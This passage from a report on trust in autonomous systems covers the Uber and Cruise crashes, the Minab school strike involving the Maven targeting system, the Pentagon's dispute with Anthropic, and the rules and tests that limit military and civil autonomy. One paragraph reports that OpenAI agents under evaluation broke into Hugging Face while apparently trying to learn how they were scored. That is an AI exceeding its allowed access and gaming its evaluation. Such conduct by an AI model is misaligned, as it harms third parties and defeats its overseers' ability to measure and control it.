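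The large number of friendly flights also made uncritical trust more dangerous. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have raised about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong more than half the time, even though the software had classified 99.975% of friendly flights correctly.

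The task force recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army kept Patriot in service, as the Navy had kept Aegis. Ordering crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would have put more pilots at risk in Iraq.

### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

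The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched its classification of her several times among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it then waited a second because the engineers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. A car at 40 miles an hour travels about 18 metres in a second. Auto-GCAS's designers also worried about false alarms, but they limited the wait so that the system could still save the aircraft.

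The employee had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little to counter their complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This fits Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the human more when a human and a machine both err, although prosecutors also have to consider what they can prove.

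Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days of the accident. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that this single accident led Uber's whole autonomous driving programme to shut down, but Uber kept the programme for nearly three more years. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two people in each car, and sold the unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020. By then the unit was also losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had badly damaged Uber's main business.

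One death is weak evidence of how dangerous Uber's cars were. They had driven roughly three million miles. If average human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would have about a 3% chance of one over that distance. That figure makes the crash look more damning than it is, because people calculate the odds for Uber because Uber had the accident. Several companies were testing cars at the time, and the chance that at least one of them would have a fatal crash early on was higher.

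### Cruise and its regulators

The accident that led to the downfall of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then wrongly registered a side collision and pulled over, as it was programmed to do after one, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

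The next day, Cruise staff met regulators and played them a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the company's leaders had set out to deceive them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the danger to the public and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. It is therefore unclear whether Cruise would have kept the permits if it had given a frank account. The collision and the dragging cast doubt on Cruise's engineering. The omission also cast doubt on its integrity, which the Defense Science Board counts as part of trustworthiness. Regulators depend on companies for much of what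 they know about the cars, so doubts about a company's honesty also weaken its other safety evidence.

After the accident, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Cruise also paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety agency and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. More than a year after the accident, in December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was probably one cause among several.

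### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there has been no final count. The mission found that the school was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The American government rejected the report.

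The origin of the mistake is fairly well established. The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, the analyst recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. A play area was also publicly visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

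AI's contribution is much less clear. Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. Maven also drew on Anthropic's model Claude. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used the two to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although staff can work on many targets at once and may have prepared some long before.

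Early accounts mostly cleared the software. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered AI and thought it an unlikely cause. Former officials told Albergotti that the base was probably on a list Central Command had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the school. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

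Later reports attributed a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted staff to check the outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored the alerts for "expediency".

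Bloomberg's account resembles the Patriot accidents, in which crews accepted a wrong classification, while CNN's is closer to the *Vincennes*, where the crew did not use correct information that was available. Both accounts could be true, since staff in a hurry have a reason to accept a recommendation that saves time and to dismiss a warning that would slow them down. If that happened here, the staff relied on whichever outputs let them continue, and it would be misleading to say that they trusted the software too much or too little.

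O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside the government can yet settle the matter. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command carried out an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Even if Maven did recommend the school, officers might have attacked it anyway from the old list. In 1999, without such software, outdated maps led American planners to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. To hold Maven responsible, investigators would need to show that a slower process would have caught the error. That is plausible, since Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, but Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts. Hindsight may also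 make the error look easier to catch than it was, since a playground is easy to see for someone who already knows that the building is a school. Nobody has published how many of the other targets had equally old records.

The armed forces responded by relying on AI for more of the checking. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so it can reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Central Command also tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, which contained the original error. Pentagon officials said in September that more than 100,000 personnel used the system (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

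Members of Congress were more troubled, and more than 120 Democrats wrote to the defence secretary to ask how far the forces had used AI in the strikes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing in September argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The strike is relevant to the common proposal to make AI acceptable by having a person approve each action, but it is not evidence about fully autonomous weapons, because Maven only recommends targets.

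### How far distrust spreads

A failure can reduce trust in one company, one type of machine or autonomy in general. Regulators have mostly blamed the company. Arizona suspended only Uber, and in December 2018 Waymo began a paid taxi service in Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe, where Herzberg had died. California suspended Cruise but let Waymo continue in San Francisco, and Waymo opened its service there to everyone in June 2024.

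The public may judge other systems by one system's failure. In experiments published in 2023, the marketing researchers Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung found that people who learned of an error by a government algorithm expected other algorithms to fail too. People generalised less from one human official's error to other officials. The researchers call this effect "algorithmic transference" and attribute it to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are.

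Opinion polls give only mixed evidence that accidents reduced trust. The share of American drivers who told AAA they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, after Herzberg's death. But the share had been about that high in early 2017, and a Tesla driver had also died in a crash with Autopilot engaged five days after Herzberg. Fear hardly changed between AAA's surveys before and after the Cruise accident.

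In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

A failure should spread distrust to other machines only if they share its cause. Uber itself designed the one-second delay, so that was no reason to doubt Waymo's cars, but the employee's inattention was a reason to doubt any car that relied on a bored person to intervene. Many companies program their cars to pull over after a collision, so they had reason to check whether their cars could also drag someone. The outdated record at Minab could have misled any targeting software that used the same database, as well as officers working without software.

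### Whether trust recovers

The Navy's and the Army's continued use of Aegis and Patriot is weak evidence of restored trust, because neither service had a ready substitute. None of the inquiries measured what crews thought before and after the accident, so they would not have recorded a sailor who lost faith in Aegis but stayed at his post. The Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, and Kane and Chaudhry warn that such haste could produce this kind of hidden distrust. They argue that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it in the field.

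Passengers and companies can switch to another operator more easily. Cruise never carried paying passengers without a driver again, while Waymo's ridership in San Francisco grew. Uber sold its own programme and now offers rides in Waymo's cars through its app in several cities. So although Cruise did not recover, trust in driverless taxis in general survived both accidents, at least among the people who use them.

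Regulators can stop companies from running robotaxis, and Cruise lost its permits 22 days after its accident. The Pentagon, by contrast, both uses Maven and investigates what went wrong with it. Nine months after the strike, it had published no findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Until the findings are public, Congress cannot judge whether the changes to Maven address the cause of the strike.

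## How rules and contracts limit autonomy

People who distrust an autonomous system can write their distrust into a rule or a contract, which then also binds people who trust the system. These documents are good evidence of what officials and companies will allow, but weaker evidence of their reasons, because cost, law and politics also shape the documents. For weapons, the most detailed example is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although news reports have often claimed one or the other.

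### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, engineers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A 2018 US government paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander could meet the standard without approving any particular attack if she was satisfied that a stretch of desert contained only enemy tanks and then launched a missile to search it for ten minutes.

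This flexibility lets the Pentagon require close supervision in a city and very little on the open ocean. It also makes a breach hard to prove, since an officer accused of using too little judgment can reply that the amount was appropriate.

The directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines, or munitions that an operator guides manually, for example with a laser. If Brimstone were American, the directive would cover it when it searched by radar but not when it followed a laser. The directive also does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, which may include the targeting program Maven. It lists pointing out potential targets to an operator as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, but it exempts those weapons from its senior review. A program that only recommends targets therefore avoids that review whether or not the directive covers it.

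### Who has to approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
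| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training allow for it |
| Limits and failures | The weapon should finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | Staff watch for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
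| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Approval covers a weapon only as the officials reviewed it. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change so much that it no longer fits the approval, it needs both reviews again. Under the directive, confidence in a weapon therefore extends only to a particular use, much as it did for the RAF with Brimstone. The rule is demanding for weapons that learn. A change in how the weapon operates, including one caused by machine learning, would require it to be tested again, according to the Congressional Research Service.

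Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people and an operator supervises them
- similar supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

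The exemptions cover supervised defences, of which Patriot and Aegis are the usual examples. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The exemptions are better explained by urgency than by a good record, since a base under missile attack has only seconds to respond and no slower method would work. Exempt weapons must still pass ordinary testing and legal review.

The directive also accepts some risk, whereas the commanders whom the Defense Science Board described in 2012 demanded perfection. Officials applying the directive need to see the risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. Under the definition, minimising failure does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

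In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review and its checklist. The requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment also appear elsewhere in the directive, in passages the waiver clause does not mention.

Congress has added reporting requirements. A law for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and another requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also requires the secretary to explain each waiver within 30 days of issuing it, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The committees therefore learn of a waiver after it takes effect, when the weapon may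 already be in use.

None of this requires a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose survey experiments tested Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons, was the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Yet in 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is true only if "in the loop" means that somebody decides to use the weapon, a definition broad enough to include laying a minefield.

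### What is known about the reviews

The public can read the Pentagon's procedure for reviewing autonomous weapons, but not the results of those reviews. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

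The secrecy has a military purpose, because an enemy who knew a weapon's approved targets and conditions could plan around them. But it keeps the review from reassuring the public. If officials had considered ten weapons and approved them all, they might have been lenient, or engineers might have submitted only weapons they expected to pass. Five rejections would be better evidence that the review constrains the Pentagon. Without the numbers of approvals and rejections, citizens have to rely on the Pentagon's own account of the review that is meant to justify trust in its weapons.

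### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In a strategy memo of the same date, quoted by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

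The order brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company rejected contract changes that would have removed those limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them on principle, but he held that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability. In Hill and Gerras's terms, his objection to mass surveillance was a "should not", while his objection to the weapons was mainly a "cannot", which better test results could in theory have removed.

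The Pentagon held that a supplier may not restrict lawful military use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that laws and Pentagon policies already dealt with Anthropic's concerns, and that the company had to trust the military to do the right thing. In that post, he is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon for development.

The Pentagon has a strong argument that the government, not its suppliers, should have authority over how its weapons are used. Voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly, but they have no such power over a software company. Missile makers do not choose targets. A commander also needs to know that her software will not stop mid-battle because a company lawyer reads a clause differently. If every supplier wrote its own limits, an operation that used five suppliers' products would have to satisfy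 all five sets of limits.

Anthropic's argument rests on its knowledge of where its model fails. A missile maker similarly does not pick targets, but it knows and specifies the ranges and temperatures at which the missile works, and a buyer who ignores the specification takes on the risk. Under the traditional division of liability that Matthias describes, a maker who discloses a defect leaves the decision to the user, but Anthropic wanted to keep part of the decision for itself.

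The disagreement about weapons centers on the Pentagon's claim that existing policy was enough. If the directive's review works, it should stop an unreliable model from controlling a weapon, and Anthropic's clause would then not restrict the Pentagon any further in practice. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, or waive the senior review, without asking anyone outside the government, while changing the contract would require Anthropic's agreement. The clause was therefore most valuable to Anthropic in the circumstances where the Pentagon would most want to remove it.

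OpenAI took a different approach in its agreement with the Pentagon, announced just after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The published wording lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the directive requires human judgment rather than manual control, this clause forbids little by itself. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud and under its own safeguards. The cloud restriction is a more practical limit, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre.

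### The designation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Officials normally use such powers against suppliers that might let a foreign adversary sabotage or spy on government systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's own contracts and its business with other defence contractors. Liang describes the Pentagon's actions as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm.

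Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the measures before her while the case continued. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the company's challenge. The litigation continued into the autumn.

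The spring rulings did not decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, or whether a supplier should limit its use. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and choose a more permissive supplier. A supplier's contract can therefore keep only its own model out of autonomous weapons, and only for as long as the buyer wants that model more than the freedom to use it in such weapons.

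### NSPM-11

On 5 June Trump made the Pentagon's view of suppliers general policy for national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, to the extent the law allows, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

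The rule about modification protects soldiers from losing a tool in combat or finding that it has changed overnight. It could also slow a safety repair. If a company discovered that its model misidentified ambulances, it would need the government's approval before making a material change, and officials might hesitate to interrupt an operation. Whether the rule makes forces safer would depend on how quickly officials responded.

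Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum's deadlines support that description, but it keeps some requirements for control. AI systems must be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable at every level. These requirements allow a weapon to attack without individual approval, as long as someone can monitor and correct it.

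Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The 2024 law would require Hegseth to tell the defence committees about a revision, but he would not have to tell the public.

Senator Gallego had asked Hegseth in June how he would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. This worry would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Horowitz was less concerned about the update because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law. The two men have different concerns,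 because wanting reliable weapons gives an army no reason to make war harder to start.

Basumallik and colleagues describe another timing problem. Congress has given the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The Pentagon's strategy calls for rapid adoption, so a model it adopts in January 2027 could be in use for almost a year before the assessment deadline. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year do not count as major, even though a powerful system for planning strikes might have only a few dozen.

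### Proposals in Congress

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter language in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into law. According to Liang, weapons would also have to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

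The bill's requirement for supervision and manual control would go further than the 2023 directive, which allows unsupervised weapons if senior officials approve them. If the requirement is interpreted to mean that a weapon must allow supervision throughout its flight, it would rule out drones built to finish an attack after jamming has cut off the operator. Those drones would be allowed if a weapon only needs controls that work while the link does. NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what would count as appropriate human judgment.

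The draft mostly followed a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It was not a victory for opponents of autonomous weapons, though, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. Congress had not passed a final bill by early December.

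The senators would have the Pentagon's office for operational testing check that weapons work against realistic enemies. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A requirement for rigorous testing would achieve little if too few people remained to run or review the tests.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon planned to direct the services on robotics career fields and ratings by 4 December, and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

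The career fields may matter as much as the machines, because they could create the path to promotion that Rosen thought military innovation needs. An officer who rose through robotics has less reason to protect a pilot's job, and a four-star commander can defend such officers and their budgets in Washington. If Rosen is right, the command could reduce resistance from officers protecting their careers without changing anyone's opinion of the machines' reliability.

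Creating a unified command requires a law, and the planners were due to consult Congress by the end of December on its powers over purchasing and other matters. But according to the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon evidently intends to carry out as much of the plan as it can.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Despite the word "autonomous" in its name, these can include systems that a person flies by remote control. The 2023 directive applies to every combatant command, and requires commanders to get specific approval before using autonomous weapons outside the exemptions. The new command will be subject to these provisions too unless the Pentagon rewrites them.

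### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2017 they set up a formal group of experts. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a ban. The United States does not support a ban and has argued that autonomous targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

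In recent years the experts have worked on a draft that would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate others through limits on targets, duration and area, and through human judgment and control. Their mandate was to agree on the elements of an instrument in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. They had wide support, but not from some major military powers. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly backed further work towards an agreement by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against.

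A ban on autonomous weapons signed only by countries that don't build them would have little direct effect on their use. It could still influence companies, allies and export customers, as earlier treaties on landmines did. As an alternative, the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. The declaration is not legally binding, so a government gives up little by endorsing it.

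### Civil permits and crew rules

Civil regulators also decide how much autonomy to allow, but they face no enemy and can usually wait. California approves self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Regulators can therefore review a company's record in less risky operations before they approve riskier ones. They can also withdraw one company's permit without shutting down the industry, as California did with Cruise.

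Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and an authorised company is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. For cars, the Act fills a gap like the one Matthias identified, because it names the responsible party in advance. Most Britons still opposed fully driverless cars in YouGov's poll of January 2026.

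Aviation regulators have been much less willing to remove people. American airline flights must have at least two pilots, although an autopilot does most of the flying. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. A study published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2025 could not establish that, in existing cockpits, this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The researchers were concerned that the lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated, that nobody would catch that pilot's mistakes, and that a colleague woken in an emergency would be slow to respond. The two-pilot rule protects passengers mainly in those rare moments, so a good record in ordinary flight does not show that the second pilot is unnecessary.

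Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Like Directive 3000.09, the Act does not generally require a person to approve every output. But for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

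The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The European Parliament and the national governments backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act exempts military systems.

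### Whether the rules slowed deployment

The Brimstone missile is the clearest case of a rule delaying an autonomous function. The rules of engagement kept the RAF from using its radar mode for years, but they also led to the laser seeker, which let the RAF use the missile in the meantime.

Directive 3000.09 may have worked in a similar way. A programme manager can avoid two rounds of senior approval by building a weapon with no autonomous mode, or by keeping an operator in charge of a purely defensive weapon. That would slow the development of unsupervised attack weapons but not other kinds of autonomy. The directive's reputation may also have slowed work that its text permits. Horowitz said one aim of the 2023 revision was a common understanding of the directive "both inside and outside the Pentagon", which suggests that some people inside had misunderstood it. Outsiders cannot estimate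 the size of either effect without public records of reviews and abandoned projects.

In civil transport, permits seem to help deployment more than they hinder it. Waymo built up its large Californian service under the state's permits. Without them, companies might have started sooner, but they would have had less legal certainty, and a bad crash might have led the state to ban all driverless cars instead of suspending one company. The rule requiring two pilots, however, is a barrier, and it tends to preserve itself because airlines cannot build up a safety record for flying with a lone pilot while the rule forbids it. Supporters of the change have to rely on evidence from simulators and other aircraft.

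### Competition and distrust

American officials have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In NSPM-11, Trump justified faster adoption partly by accusing competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The same behavior could be a reason for slower adoption, since a weapon an enemy has rushed into service may be unreliable. Trump favored speed because a military that adopts too late can lose a war, while an airline that waits ten years for a safer cockpit loses some money.

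Competition has changed what the Pentagon will pay for, how fast it wants to move and what terms it will accept from suppliers, but some limits remain. NSPM-11 still requires systems that people can monitor and correct, and a Republican-led committee voted for mandatory supervision and a nuclear prohibition after Hegseth had called for speed. These limits are easy to support in peacetime, though. The waiver for "urgent military need" is meant for when a rival's weapon appears and commanders want an immediate response, which is also when officials would have the least time to find out whether the response works.

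## Testing, proof, runtime monitoring and safety cases

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't specify how many. Checking for rare failures often takes more tests than is practical, so engineers also use mathematical proof, runtime monitors and safety cases.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a drone has flown *n* missions without once leaving its permitted area. If it has the same chance *p* of leaving the area on every mission, and the missions are independent of one another, the chance of *n* clean missions in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

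(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

An air force that wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the drone strays on fewer than one mission in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 missions without a failure. At a hundred missions a day, that would take more than eight years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of missions, and the air force would then need about 474,000 missions in total, without a second failure.

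Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 30 times without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 10%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. The task gets harder as cars improve, because there are fewer crashes to count. Injuries are more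 common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without one.

The required distance also depends on how much confidence people want. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses a 50% confidence level for components. That would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million, but a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass half the time, compared with one time in twenty at the 95% level.

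Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish a car's safety before its release. Waymo's cars have since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in that calculation. But they covered much of it while carrying passengers, so the strongest evidence came after the decision to release them, which it would ideally have informed. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a crash by an unready car could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

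### When old evidence stops counting

The argument holds only while the system and the way people use it stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Suppose 3,000 of the drone's 300,000 failure-free missions took place in fog. The bound for fog alone is then 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 missions. An air force that moved the drone to a foggy coast would have to rely on this bound, which is 100 times weaker than the bound from all 300,000 missions.

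Software updates cause a similar problem. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would cover about 1.8 million miles a month, so a company that updated such a fleet monthly would drive far fewer than 275 million miles on any one version.

Discarding earlier evidence after every update wastes information, since most updates probably do no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a compromise for cases where an assessor has good reason to think the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones, such as when a car tested in autumn and winter is then driven in spring and summer. The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can justify and the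 calculation assumes the worst about everything else.

A simple version shows how much prior confidence can save. Suppose design evidence makes the assessor 80% sure that the drone has no fault that could take it out of its area. The worst case for the other 20% is a failure rate just above the target of one in 100,000. After *n* clean missions, her confidence that the drone meets the target is

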